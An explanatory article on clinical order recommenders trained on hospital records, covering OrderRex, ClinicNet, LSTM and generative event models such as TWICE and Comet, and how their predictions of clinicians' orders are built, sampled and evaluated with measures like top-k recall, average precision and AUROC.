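# Clinical order recommendations from models trained on health records: what they can and cannot be trusted to predict

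## What is a clinical order recommender?

A clinical order recommender is software that uses the records of earlier patients to suggest what a doctor or nurse might order next for a patient. If clinicians at a hospital have usually ordered a certain drug after a certain diagnosis, the software suggests that drug when the diagnosis comes up again, much as an online shop suggests a second book to someone who has just bought a first. OrderRex, which a group at Stanford University published in 2015, is an early example. Later systems use neural networks and records with millions of entries.

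### Orders and the order log

An order is a clinician's instruction for a drug, test, procedure or consultation. Doctors used to write orders on paper, but most now enter them in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital record of a patient, including results and diagnoses. A 2024 review, *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, defines computerized order entry as a system that sends each order directly to whoever must carry it out, such as the pharmacy or laboratory.

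An order contains more detail than people usually mention in conversation. *CAREAgent* (2026), which presents software agents that write orders from a patient's record, breaks a drug order into its name, dose, route, frequency, duration, priority and reason. Its example is aspirin, one tablet by mouth once a day for seven days, for a patient with a coronary stent. Hospital catalogs hold separate entries for many such variants, so a doctor who has decided on a scan still has to choose the right entry. In *One Score, Two Speeds* (2025), Singh, Agarwal and colleagues retrieved the 20 catalog entries that best matched each of 214 real ordering cases, and 54% of those lists contained near-duplicate names.

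A hospital's order log is the time-stamped record of every order its clinicians place. Recommenders learn from this log, usually together with diagnosis codes and test results. In *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2016) used the records of more than 74,000 Stanford inpatients. The records contained over 11 million entries, each linking one item to one patient at one time, and more than 27,000 distinct items. Most items were rare, so removing those that occurred fewer than 256 times cut 89% of the items but only 5% of the entries. The researchers also removed routine instructions such as checking vital signs, which left 1,270 orders for the software to choose from.

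Researchers also simplify the orders themselves. For *ClinicNet*, a neural-network recommender from the same university, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) merged brands and ignored dose and frequency, so Norco and Vicodin pills both became "Acetaminophen-Hydrocodone (Oral)". Such a model's predictions are therefore less specific than the orders clinicians sign, so it can suggest a painkiller but the clinician still has to choose the dose.

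### A patient with pneumonia

Suppose a 68-year-old man comes to the emergency department with fever, cough and shortness of breath. The doctor listens to his chest and suspects pneumonia. She opens the order screen, types a few letters into the search box and picks a chest X-ray. The patient is invented, but all his orders except the X-ray come from Chen and colleagues' lists of the orders most characteristic of pneumonia admissions at Stanford.

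Then she searches for "pneumonia" and finds an order set, a fixed list of orders that a hospital committee has written for one situation. She ticks only the blood count and blood cultures. The X-ray shows a shadow on the right lung. She orders two antibiotics and, a little later, an inhaled drug to open the airways.

| Time | What the order log records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 21:04 | Chest X-ray | Crackling sounds low in the right lung |
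| 21:06 | Complete blood count | She orders one for everybody she admits |
| 21:06 | Blood cultures | Her supervisor always asks for them |
| 21:50 | Ceftriaxone, intravenous | He has not been in hospital for years, so resistant bacteria are unlikely |
| 21:50 | Azithromycin, intravenous | The same reasoning |
| 22:15 | Albuterol-ipratropium, inhaled | A wheeze, and a feeling that he looked worse than his numbers |

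The middle column doesn't show that she ordered the cultures to please a supervisor but thought about the antibiotics. It also doesn't show whether she was right. If the man turns out to have heart failure, the six rows stay the same. Some of the missing information may be in the doctors' notes in the EHR, which some models read. Wang and colleagues gave their model only structured entries: past orders, diagnosis codes, laboratory results, treatment teams, demographics and the time.

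A recommender would appear beside the search box. On an ordinary order screen, the results area stays blank until the doctor types something. *OrderRex clinical user testing* (Kumar, Aikens and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which physicians used a working imitation of Stanford's order screen. In this version, two lists of ten suggestions, headed "Common Orders" and "Related Orders", filled the results area as soon as the patient's presenting symptom was known. Both lists changed with every order the physician entered, and the physician could ignore them and keep typing.

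A made-up example shows how the two lists differ. Of 1,000 earlier admissions, 50 were for pneumonia. Doctors ordered a blood count for 45 of the 50 pneumonia patients and 800 of the other 950 patients. They ordered azithromycin for 30 of the pneumonia patients and 10 of the others. "Common Orders" ranks orders by positive predictive value, which here means the share of pneumonia patients who got the order. That is 90% for the blood count and 60% for azithromycin, so the blood count comes first.

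But nearly everyone gets a blood count. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of an order among patients with the diagnosis by the odds among patients without it, brings this out:

- blood count: (45/5) ÷ (800/150) ≈ 1.7
- azithromycin: (30/20) ÷ (10/940) = 141

"Related Orders" ranks the second kind of item higher. It sorts orders by the P-value from Fisher's exact test, which measures how unlikely a split this lopsided would be if the order had nothing to do with the diagnosis. This puts azithromycin at the top. A doctor who would never forget the blood count may well find this list more useful than the other.

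### Three uses

The most common use of an order recommender is to rank the orders a clinician is likely to place next. At each new entry in a patient's record, ClinicNet estimates the probability that a clinician will place each of 1,639 orders within the next 24 hours, and a screen could show the most likely ones. Recommenders can also help with outpatient referrals. In *Graph-based clinical recommender*, Fouladvand, Reyes Gomez and colleagues (2023) trained a model on patients whom Stanford's primary care doctors had referred to endocrinology or hematology. It predicts which tests and procedures the specialist will order at the first visit, so that the referring doctor could start them while the patient waits for an appointment that may be months away.

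A model can also recommend an existing order set, which is a list of orders written by a committee. Stanford had 610 order sets in the ClinicNet data, and to find one, a clinician has to know it exists or guess its name. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to predict which set a clinician would use in the next day. For a patient with pneumonia, the committee's list would be on the screen before the doctor typed anything. They tried this partly because physicians had been uneasy with lists from an algorithm they could not interpret, whereas they already knew the committees' lists. This division of labor is sensible because the model chooses only which list to open, and people who can defend each item have written the list. The drawbacks are that each list is the same for every patient and somebody has to update it by hand.

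The third use is to flag orders that the model ranks as very unlikely. If the doctor orders a chemotherapy drug for the man with pneumonia, perhaps because she has the wrong patient's chart open, a model of past orders will give that order a very low probability, and the software can prompt her to check it. This kind of alarm compares an order with past practice, while other checks use different standards. *How artificial intelligence can help us 'Choose Wisely'* (2021) proposes software that would test incoming orders against guidelines and the patient's own record. It would reject the plainly inappropriate ones and send doubtful ones, such as a blood transfusion for a fairly stable patient, to an expert for a second opinion. In *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning*, King, Abraham and colleagues (2021) tried to predict mistakes in drug orders that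 clinicians had caught themselves.

### Assistants that draft orders from speech

Hospitals can also buy a product that looks similar to an order recommender but does a different job. Oracle (2026) announced on February 2 that its Clinical AI Agent, which already wrote visit notes, would also draft orders in the United States by listening to the appointment. The drafts cover tests, imaging, prescriptions, referrals and follow-up visits. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* reports that they go to the physician for review and approval. According to HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026), if the doctor mentions a drug, the software infers the likely dose, frequency and pharmacy and fills in the form.

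In that case the doctor has already decided what to order, and the software finds the matching catalog entry. A recommender suggests an order before the doctor has decided, or one the doctor would otherwise have missed. Singh and colleagues at Oracle Health make the same distinction between their system and recommenders that use a patient's history. Their model takes an intended order and ranks 20 candidate catalog entries. In 56% of 214 cases, its top-ranked entry was the one the clinician had signed.

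The distinction between entering the order a physician intends and recommending one is not always clear. HLTH reports that Oracle's product also consults the patient's history, earlier orders and the physician's saved favorites when it proposes tests and doses. In the cases Singh and colleagues used, another language model wrote out the intended order from the context of the visit, and 38% of these intentions named only a broad clinical goal. Software that picks a particular scan because the goal was "look for a clot" makes part of the clinical choice.

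### From counting pairs to simulating records

OrderRex adapted the method behind Amazon's "customers who bought A also bought B" for use on one year of Stanford records, covering more than 18,000 patients. For each pair of items in the records, its developers computed how often the second followed the first within a given time, for example how often a patient got a chest X-ray within an hour of a heart tracing. To test the software, they gave it the first four hours of a new patient's record and compared its ten likeliest orders with what doctors went on to order that day. It did better than a fixed list of the hospital's most common orders, according to a plain-language summary, Atlas of Science's *OrderRex*.

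Counts of pairs are easy to inspect, but they miss patterns that depend on many items at once, which was the argument for neural networks. ClinicNet's network takes 19,661 numbers as input for each prediction, most of them counts of how often an item occurred in the patient's last day, week, month and whole record. This input still leaves out most of the sequence of events. Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues had already gone further on a related problem in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (2018). They turned the entire records of 216,221 patients at two medical centers, including notes, into sequences totaling nearly 47 billion data points, and trained networks on them to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, readmission and discharge diagnoses.

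The latest models treat a patient's health record much as a language model treats text. *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025) defines the task as predicting the next clinical event from a patient's history up to time *t*. An order is one kind of event. *EHR-R1* (2025), which adapts a language model to health records, uses nearly the same prompt to predict the next order, prescription, transfer or diagnosis.

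A model that can predict any kind of event in a patient's record can add its prediction to the record and predict again from there. Models that do this are called generative event models, and each continuation they produce is a simulated future for the patient. Little of this work has involved clinicians using the models; Kumar and colleagues noted in 2020 that most earlier studies had only analyzed stored data.

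### Predicted orders and appropriate orders

Since OrderRex, the training label (the answer a recommender learns to predict) has been what a clinician ordered, which may differ from what the patient needed. The model therefore predicts orders that are likely given the record, whether or not they are appropriate. An order is appropriate if it is right for this patient, given what a careful clinician could know at the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that physicians make mistakes, so their label is not a true gold standard. They considered having experts vet the decisions but judged it largely infeasible for a dataset of 35 million entries.

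The orders doctors place are usually the ones their patients should get, since doctors are mostly competent. The two differ where a bad habit is common across the profession. Atlas of Science gives the example of heart attack patients, a quarter of whom may not receive the aspirin they should. Those patients are labeled "no aspirin" in the training data, so training rewards a model for predicting the omission.

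The man with pneumonia shows the opposite error. In the Stanford data for 2012, vancomycin and piperacillin-tazobactam rank third and fourth among the orders most associated with a pneumonia admission, ahead of the ceftriaxone his doctor chose. Chen and colleagues associate both drugs with treating antibiotic-resistant bacteria. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* reports a trial meant to reduce the overuse of such broad antibiotics. It identifies pneumonia as a major reason for that overuse and attributes much of it to doctors' uncertainty about patients whose risk of resistant infection is actually low.

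He is such a patient. A recommender that had learned the 2012 pattern perfectly would show his doctor vancomycin near the top of the list, and that would be an accurate prediction of what doctors do. An alarm for unusual orders would not help him either, because vancomycin is not an unusual order for pneumonia.

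## How does a sequence model turn a patient's record into a predicted order?

A sequence model is a neural network that takes events in time order and predicts what comes next. Networks work on numbers, so developers first convert the patient's record into a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed, numbered list called the vocabulary. Training then adjusts the network until it predicts each next token well. A final step turns those predictions into the probability of a particular order, such as vancomycin within 24 hours.

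Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, built a generative event model this way from the intensive care records of Mass General Brigham, an academic health system in Massachusetts. Their data cover 141,556 patients and 959 million time-stamped events from adult stays that began between 2017 and 2025. For each hospital visit, they included everything from a day before the patient entered intensive care to a day after the patient last left it. They trained the model on 127,332 patients and kept the rest for testing.

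### Rewriting the record as tokens

In TWICE, a patient's sequence starts with sex, race, ethnicity, age band and year of admission. The diagnoses already on the patient's problem list come next, followed by the events of the visit until discharge.

The model represents a drug order as up to three tokens, taken from the drug's code in the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification. The code for ceftriaxone is J01DD04, where J01 stands for antibiotics that act throughout the body, DD for one family of them, and 04 for ceftriaxone. Azithromycin is J01FA10. The two drugs have the same first token, so what the network learns about when doctors start antibiotics applies to both. Diagnosis codes are split in the same way. The tokens don't include the dose or whether the patient received the drug.

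A network can't learn much from a handful of examples, so Lyu and colleagues replaced any code that appeared for fewer than 0.5% of training patients (about 640 people) with a broader code or, failing that, with a token meaning "other". The model can't suggest a drug by name if its code was replaced by "other". The replacement also weakens any alarm for unusual orders, because the drugs the alarm should catch are the most likely to share that token.

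A numeric result takes two tokens, one for the test and one for the size of the result. To get the second, the researchers sort all the training values for that test and cut them into ten equal groups, called deciles. Deciles put results in different units on one scale, but they hide differences among extreme values. Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Before Training* that potassium values of 5.5 and 7.0 probably fall into the same decile, although the higher one is far more dangerous. The model would then get the same token for two patients whose doctors would order very different things. The top potassium decile in TWICE starts somewhere between 4.8 and 5.7, depending on the laboratory code.

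Lee and colleagues trained 156 models on the records of a Boston hospital to compare ways of writing records as tokens, and found that dividing test results into finer groups gave no consistent improvement. Merging the test and its decile into a single token helped most. Lyu and colleagues also tried 30 groups and gained almost nothing. Both teams mostly tested predictions of outcomes such as death, abnormal results and breathing support, so it is still unclear whether finer groups help predict orders that depend on an extreme value.

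Elapsed time is also encoded as tokens. TWICE marks each gap of at least a minute between events with one of seven interval tokens, from "1–5 minutes" to "12 hours or more". These tokens are the network's only information about how much time has passed. Lee and colleagues' predictions improved marginally when they dropped such tokens, but they were making predictions from the network's internal state. A model that simulates a patient's future needs the tokens to track time in the simulation.

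The man with pneumonia would be in TWICE's data only if he had gone on to intensive care. Slightly simplified, his evening would look like this (the blood result is invented):

| Time | Event | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 21:04 | Doctor orders a chest X-ray | chest X-ray |
| | 36 minutes pass | 30–60 min |
| 21:40 | A high white cell count comes back | white cell count, decile 10 |
| | 10 minutes pass | 5–15 min |
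| 21:50 | Doctor orders ceftriaxone | J01, DD, 04 |
| 21:50 | Doctor orders azithromycin | J01, FA, 10 |
| | 25 minutes pass | 15–30 min |
| 22:15 | Doctor orders albuterol-ipratropium | R03, AL, 02 |

The blood count she ordered at 21:06 has no row in TWICE's data, which contain laboratory results but not laboratory orders. The model can therefore predict that a result will appear, but not that a doctor will order the test. *PRISM* (Levine, Santerre and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller model of patients with chest pain that has one token for ordering a test and another for its result, but none for treatments. Which orders a model can predict depends on decisions like these, made before training begins.

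The two antibiotics share a time stamp, but one has to come before the other in the row. Levine and colleagues note that this makes simultaneous events look like a sequence of decisions. Within each minute, TWICE puts measurements before treatments and sorts events of the same kind alphabetically by code. When Lyu and colleagues shuffled events of the same kind during training, average performance hardly changed, but the model generated ventilator settings far too often. Its mean predicted probability of new ventilation was 0.19, while the true rate was 0.06.

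### From a running memory to attention

An older sequence model, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads the record once, updating a memory as it goes. *Predicting Inpatient Medication Orders From Electronic Health Record Data* (Rough, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes an LSTM trained on hospital patients at the University of California, San Francisco. One patient's record can contain hundreds of thousands of entries, so the researchers divided it into 12-hour steps. If a nurse charted four heart rates in one step, the model combined them into a weighted average.

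The LSTM processes the steps from oldest to newest. At each step, it computes which parts of its memory to keep and what to add from the new data. After the last step, the network's output layer turns the memory into a probability for each of 990 drugs.

This design has two drawbacks. The network has to fit the whole history into a memory of fixed size, and it loses the order of events within a 12-hour step, such as whether a fever came before or after an antibiotic.

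A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token in its window instead of a running memory. To predict the next token, it computes how much weight to give each earlier one, a process called attention. When predicting the token after "white cell count, decile 10", a trained network might put heavy weight on the X-ray and little on the patient's year of admission. "Decoder-only" means that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the network can't look ahead at the answer. TWICE stacks 12 such layers and has 79.3 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

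At the end, the network gives every token *v* in its vocabulary of 4,986 a score *z*. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) ÷ Σ exp(z(u)), summed over all tokens u in the vocabulary

TWICE's context window holds 2,048 tokens, but the training data average about 10,000 tokens per hospital visit. During a long stay, the window therefore no longer includes the early days, including the reason for admission.

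### What training rewards

Take a toy vocabulary of five tokens:

- BP: a nurse charts a blood pressure
- LAB: a laboratory result arrives
- NOR: a doctor orders norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure
- 12H: twelve hours pass
- END: the patient leaves the hospital

After some history, the network gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.08, 0.20 and 0.02. Training compares these with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the next-token cross-entropy loss. Over a sequence of T tokens it is

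L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The penalty is −ln 0.50 = 0.69 if the next event was a blood pressure and −ln 0.08 = 2.53 if it was the norepinephrine order. Training makes small changes to the parameters to lower the average penalty over billions of tokens.

TWICE had an average loss of 0.630 on records held out of training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 53% for the token that actually came next. A model that uses only the preceding token had a loss of 2.98, which corresponds to about 5%.

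That average mostly reflects routine charting. When Lyu and colleagues sampled 571,002 positions from other patients' records, 71% held a bedside or ventilator code or the decile of a value, and 1.4% held a drug order. The loss gives every token the same weight, so a network can achieve a low loss by learning routine patterns such as when nurses take blood pressures. Drug orders are among the hardest tokens for TWICE to predict.

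Doctors often place several orders together, which raises another difficulty. In Rough and colleagues' training data, the median order event contained three drugs. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so in a model with one token per drug, ceftriaxone and azithromycin can't both have a next-token probability above one half, even if the doctor is certain to order both. Rough and colleagues therefore had their model predict separately, for each of the 990 drugs, whether a doctor would order it in the next ten minutes.

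The standard loss for such multi-label problems passes each score through a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives every label its own probability between 0 and 1. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026), which uses it to tag findings that occur together in radiology reports, writes it as

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ ln σ(zᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − σ(zᵢ))]

where yᵢ is 1 if label i applies and 0 if it doesn't. Say the network gives ceftriaxone and azithromycin 0.9 each and vancomycin 0.2, and the doctor orders the first two. The loss is 0.11 + 0.11 + 0.22, or about 0.43. Had she ordered vancomycin as well, its share would have risen from 0.22 to 1.61, and training would have pushed the vancomycin score up for patients like him. Neither loss has a term for whether the patient needed the drug.

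The multi-label approach can recommend combinations of orders that no doctor would give. Suppose half the doctors would give one antibiotic, half would give another, and nobody would give both. The network's best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each, so a list built from those probabilities suggests both. A next-token model can do better because it can lower the probability of the second drug once the first is in the sequence.

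### Comet: the same method on 118 million patients

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same method to Epic Cosmos, a database of de-identified records from 310 health systems that use Epic's record software. The resulting Comet models come in three sizes. TWICE is between the two smaller ones in size, which have 62 million and 119 million parameters.

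| | TWICE | Comet (largest) |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Intensive care, one health system | Office visits to hospital stays, 310 health systems |
| Patients | 141,556 | 118 million |
| Events | 959 million | 115 billion |
| Vocabulary | 4,986 tokens | 7,105 tokens |
| Parameters | 79.3 million | 1 billion |
| Tokens processed in training | 57 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| Window | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
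| Longest time token | 12 hours or more | about 6 months |

Waxler and colleagues first trained many small models and found that the best use of a given amount of computing was about 1,000 training tokens for each parameter. Even Cosmos doesn't have enough tokens for a billion parameters at that ratio, so the largest Comet model went through its data about a dozen times. TWICE went through its much smaller dataset 36 times.

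The two models also place diagnoses at different points in the visit. Cosmos dates a diagnosis only to the day, so Waxler and colleagues put it at the start of the visit. In a Comet record, the code for pneumonia would come before the X-ray that revealed it. A model predicting the doctor's next order halfway through the visit would then already have the diagnosis she was still trying to make. When they tested early diagnosis, Waxler and colleagues avoided starting predictions inside the visit where the diagnosis was made, partly because of this risk. But an order recommender has to make predictions during the visit. Lyu and colleagues put the visit's diagnoses at discharge, so they can't influence those predictions.

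### Reading a probability from the output layer

Reading an order's probability directly from the output layer takes the least compute. Rough and colleagues' model produces probabilities for all 990 drugs at once, and a screen could show the ten highest. Wang and colleagues' ClinicNet, which uses counts of past events rather than a sequence, also produces its probabilities in one pass. But training fixes what the probabilities refer to, so a model trained to predict orders within ten minutes can't give the probability of an order by tomorrow morning.

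The output layer of a next-token model gives the probability that an order is the very next entry in the record. Ceftriaxone has three tokens, so its probability is the product of three probabilities. If J01 has probability 0.10, DD after J01 has 0.60, and 04 after both has 0.90, the probability of ceftriaxone is 0.054. This probability will be very low whenever a blood pressure is due next, even if the antibiotic is certain to follow five minutes later, so it is a poor guide to what the patient will get today.

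### Counting simulated futures

To answer questions about a period of time, a generative event model generates possible continuations of the patient's record. TWICE starts from the last 2,048 tokens of the record, draws one token at random according to the softmax probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Each time token moves a clock forward by the geometric midpoint of the interval it represents, so a "1–4 hours" token adds √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. A simulated future ends when the patient is discharged or dies, when the clock passes 30 days, or when the future reaches 8,192 tokens. TWICE samples 50 futures for each patient.

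The estimated probability that an event occurs within a horizon of h hours is

p̂ = (futures in which the event occurs within h) ÷ (futures that decide the question)

A generated future counts as a yes if the event occurs in time, and as a no if it reaches the horizon or the end of the stay without the event. If it runs out of tokens first, it is undecided and left out of both counts.

With the five toy tokens, ten futures, a budget of six tokens and the question "will a doctor order norepinephrine within 24 hours?", the count might go as follows:

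| Future | Tokens drawn | Norepinephrine within 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BP, 12H, NOR | Yes |
| 2 | BP, 12H, BP, 12H | No |
| 3 | BP, LAB, BP, LAB, BP, BP | Undecided |
| 4 | 12H, LAB, 12H | No |
| 5 | BP, NOR | Yes |
| 6 | LAB, 12H, END | No |
| 7 | BP, BP, 12H, BP, LAB, BP | Undecided |
| 8 | 12H, BP, 12H | No |
| 9 | LAB, BP, 12H, 12H | No |
| 10 | BP, 12H, BP, NOR | Yes |

The event occurs in three futures and not in five, so the estimate is 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375. If the two undecided futures had been continued until they were decided, the estimate could have been anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5.

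Dropping these two futures probably makes norepinephrine look less likely than it is. Both contain many measurements, and nurses measure sicker patients more often, so norepinephrine was probably more likely in them. Lyu and colleagues found that the same kind of bias can make death in hospital look too likely, because the futures that finish within the token budget tend to be those of patients who die or go home soon, while long stays run out of tokens. In one version of their model, a budget of 4,096 tokens made predicted deaths 8% more common than in the training data, and doubling the budget removed the excess. In the final version of the model, TWICE, the excess was 12% at both budgets.

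Order predictions are less affected by this because they usually cover a short period. For tasks with a horizon of two days or less, including predicting an imaging order within six hours, 91% to 100% of TWICE's simulated futures were enough to determine the outcome. For death in hospital, only 70% were, even with the longer budget. If none of a patient's futures determines the outcome, TWICE uses the rate in the training data, whereas Waxler and colleagues exclude the patient from the evaluation.

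Researchers can use the same 50 futures to answer any question that the tokens can express. Because ATC codes group related drugs, they can find any insulin by looking for codes that begin with A10A. Lyu and colleagues used this to ask how often doctors order insulin within two hours of a dangerously high potassium result, without further training. Waxler and colleagues ran 20 futures to the end of a visit and collected every drug, test and procedure in them, which comes close to drafting the visit's orders. Researchers can also add a treatment to the record before sampling, to see what the model predicts will follow.

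Sampling takes TWICE about 12 seconds per patient on one high-end graphics processor. Lyu and colleagues think this is fast enough to refresh an intensive care unit's forecasts every few hours, but it is slow for a screen that should change with each order the doctor enters. Counting is also coarse, since with 50 futures, an order that appears in none of them gets a probability of zero.

Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, combine the two readouts. At every step of a simulated future the network has already computed the probability that the order comes next, and plain counting throws that number away. Suppose that along future 2 the probabilities of norepinephrine at the four steps were 0.08, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.07. Counting scores this future as 0. One of their methods, SCOPE, adds the four numbers and scores it as 0.30. The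 other, REACH, computes the chance that the order would have come up at least once:

1 − (0.92 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.93) ≈ 0.27

The estimate is then the average score over all the futures. SCOPE's sum can exceed 1, so it isn't always a valid probability. REACH's score can't exceed 1, but REACH works only on futures without the order. The model would therefore have to regenerate futures 1, 5 and 10 from the point where norepinephrine appeared, with that token forbidden. Solo and colleagues proved that both methods give, on average, the probability that counting estimates. On 11 outcomes, the methods matched the accuracy of counting over 100 futures with a median of 2.5 to 3.4 times fewer generated tokens.

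Their formulas treat an event as a single token. In TWICE and Comet, a drug takes three tokens, so the network would have to compute all three probabilities at every step, and the extra passes would cancel part of the saving.

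## How well do the models predict what clinicians order?

Researchers test a recommender by running it on a past patient's record up to some moment and comparing the orders it ranks most likely with what clinicians ordered next. In the two large hospital studies described below, patients received about a third of the suggested orders within a day. The same models score above 0.9 out of 1 on AUROC, another common measure. Both results are accurate, so a performance claim means little unless the measure is stated.

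### Four measures of a ranked list

Suppose a model ranks 990 drugs for the man with pneumonia before his doctor has ordered any. That evening she orders ceftriaxone, which the model had ranked 2nd, azithromycin, ranked 5th, and albuterol-ipratropium, ranked 40th.

- **Precision** is the share of suggestions that the clinician orders. If the screen shows ten drugs, she orders two of them, so precision is 20%.
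- **Top-k recall** is the share of her orders that were among the model's k likeliest suggestions. Two of her three drugs were in the top ten, so top-10 recall is 67%.
- **Average precision** rewards a model for putting the right drugs near the top. It takes the precision at each rank where a drug she ordered appears (1/2, 2/5 and 3/40) and averages them, which gives 0.325.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model scores a random drug she ordered above a random drug she didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here there are 3 × 987 = 2,961 such pairs. The model has 41 of them the wrong way round, so AUROC is 0.986.

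If the model had instead ranked the three drugs 12th, 15th and 50th, a ten-item screen would show none of them, and top-10 recall would be zero. AUROC would still be 0.976, because only 71 pairs would be in the wrong order. Most of the 990 drugs are ones nobody would give this man, such as drugs for labor, and each one ranked below ceftriaxone raises the AUROC.

The same thing happens when a model makes a single yes-or-no prediction about a rare order. Say 1% of patients will get the order, and the model flags 90% of them and 10% of everybody else. A model like that typically has an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher. The share of its flags that are correct is

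precision = (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

If 100 of 10,000 patients will get an order, a model that flags 90 of them and 10% of the other patients will also flag 990 who won't get it. For half of its flags to be correct, the model would have to flag fewer than 1% of the other patients while still flagging the same 90.

Average precision and top-k recall depend mainly on the top of the list, which is the part a doctor would see. Random guessing gives an average precision about equal to the share of candidates that are correct, so a score of 0.24 would be very good if one candidate in a hundred were correct but worse than guessing if half were.

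### Drug orders at a San Francisco hospital

Before 2020, most attempts to predict drug orders covered a single condition, made one prediction per visit or per day, or predicted only broad drug classes. Rough and colleagues set out to predict specific drugs for all adult inpatients at any point in their stay. They used the records of 76,488 patients from 2012 to 2016, which included about 3 million occasions when a clinician ordered drugs. On each occasion, their LSTM used the patient's record up to that point to rank 990 drugs by how likely the clinician was to order them within ten minutes. No patient in the test group appeared in the training data.

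They compared the LSTM with two simpler methods, logistic regression and a frequency list. For each drug, logistic regression gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. The frequency list ranks drugs by how often clinicians order them for a given hospital service, such as cardiology, at a given time since admission. It uses no other information about the patient.

| | Top-5 recall | Top-10 recall | Top-25 recall |
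|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39% | 55% | 75% |
| LSTM without medication history | 36% | 52% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 34% | 49% | 69% |
| Frequency list | 21% | 32% | 53% |

The frequency list achieves more than half of the LSTM's top-10 recall, but it had a small unfair advantage because it used the service that discharged the patient, which a doctor may not know on the first day. Logistic regression, which used the same patient data as the LSTM in a cruder form, comes within six points of the LSTM's recall. Most of the LSTM's gain over the frequency list therefore came from using the patient's record, and a smaller part came from reading the record in sequence.

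Even a perfect model couldn't reach 100% top-10 recall, because clinicians sometimes order more than ten drugs at once. About 7% of order events contained ten or more. When Rough and colleagues changed the measure so that correct drugs no longer took up any of the ten places, the LSTM's recall rose to 62%.

The LSTM and logistic regression had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.977 and 0.956, but the LSTM had a larger area under the precision-recall curve (which is close to average precision), at 0.299 compared with 0.193. Both models do far better than chance. Only two or three of the 990 drugs are correct on a typical occasion, so guessing would give a precision-recall area well below 0.01.

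Accuracy also depended on the kind of patient. Top-10 recall was 77% in obstetrics, where 27 drugs account for 80% of orders. It was 50% in general medicine, where 109 drugs account for the same share and where the man with pneumonia would probably be treated. The drugs the LSTM predicted best included oxytocin, carboprost and methylergonovine, all used around childbirth.

Rough and colleagues followed one patient in detail, a kidney transplant recipient with signs of a respiratory infection. On the first evening, the model's top 15 included six of the eight drugs in one order, including drugs to protect the transplanted kidney. It ranked the other two, a clonidine skin patch for blood pressure and alprazolam for anxiety, 81st and 256th. Clonidine tablets ranked 36th. Two days later the patient's blood pressure rose sharply, and the injected drug the doctor chose was in the top ten.

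The models made all these predictions when a clinician was already placing a drug order. This makes the task easier, because the model doesn't have to predict whether the patient needs a new drug. Rough and colleagues acknowledge that a working system would need another way to decide when to run, and they suggest running it whenever a clinician opens the order screen. But clinicians also open that screen for other orders, such as X-rays, so the model would sometimes run when the patient didn't need a new drug. A model that runs only when someone opens the screen also can't remind clinicians about a drug no one is thinking of, and some heart attack patients never get aspirin for that reason.

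The researchers also found that, within 24 hours, clinicians had ordered 60% of the model's top suggestions and 35% of the drugs in its top ten. The paper's abstract reports a higher figure, 93%, but this is the share of top-ten lists that contained at least one drug a clinician ordered within a day. That is a much easier test, because a single common painkiller can be enough to pass it.

### ClinicNet and the committee's lists

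ClinicNet covers tests and procedures as well as drugs. It is a feed-forward network rather than a sequence model, so it passes counts of past events through a series of layers once, without memory or attention. Unlike Rough and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also made predictions at moments when nobody was placing an order. They trained on records from before 2011 and tested on different patients after 2011, which is a stricter test than Rough and colleagues' random split because ordering habits change over the years.

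On the test patients, ClinicNet had an AUROC of 0.902 and an average precision of 0.240, compared with 0.805 and 0.176 for logistic regression. Wang and colleagues trained it with a loss that gives extra weight to the orders clinicians placed, which makes its probabilities harder to interpret.

The researchers also compared ClinicNet with the order sets that the hospital's committees had written. They used only the occasions when a clinician had ordered something from an order set, and they treated everything in the set as its prediction for the next 24 hours. The order sets contained 46% of the orders that clinicians placed, but clinicians ordered only 15% of the items in them. With its cutoff set to give about the same recall (47%), ClinicNet had a precision of 32%. In a list of 20 suggestions, about six of ClinicNet's would be correct, compared with about three from an order set.

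The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. A committee writes an order set to cover everyone with a condition and expects doctors to leave many items unchecked, so low precision is partly by design. The committee may also include items because doctors tend to forget them, and this test counts each item a doctor forgets as the committee's mistake. But the doctor had the order set open at the time, which made its items easier to order than anything else.

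ClinicNet predicted which of 610 order sets a clinician would use, and was compared with a table of how often clinicians had used each set for each admission diagnosis. Which of the two predicted better depended on the measure.

| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicNet | 0.960 | 0.311 |
| Frequency by admission diagnosis | 0.975 | 0.199 |
| Logistic regression | 0.769 | 0.118 |

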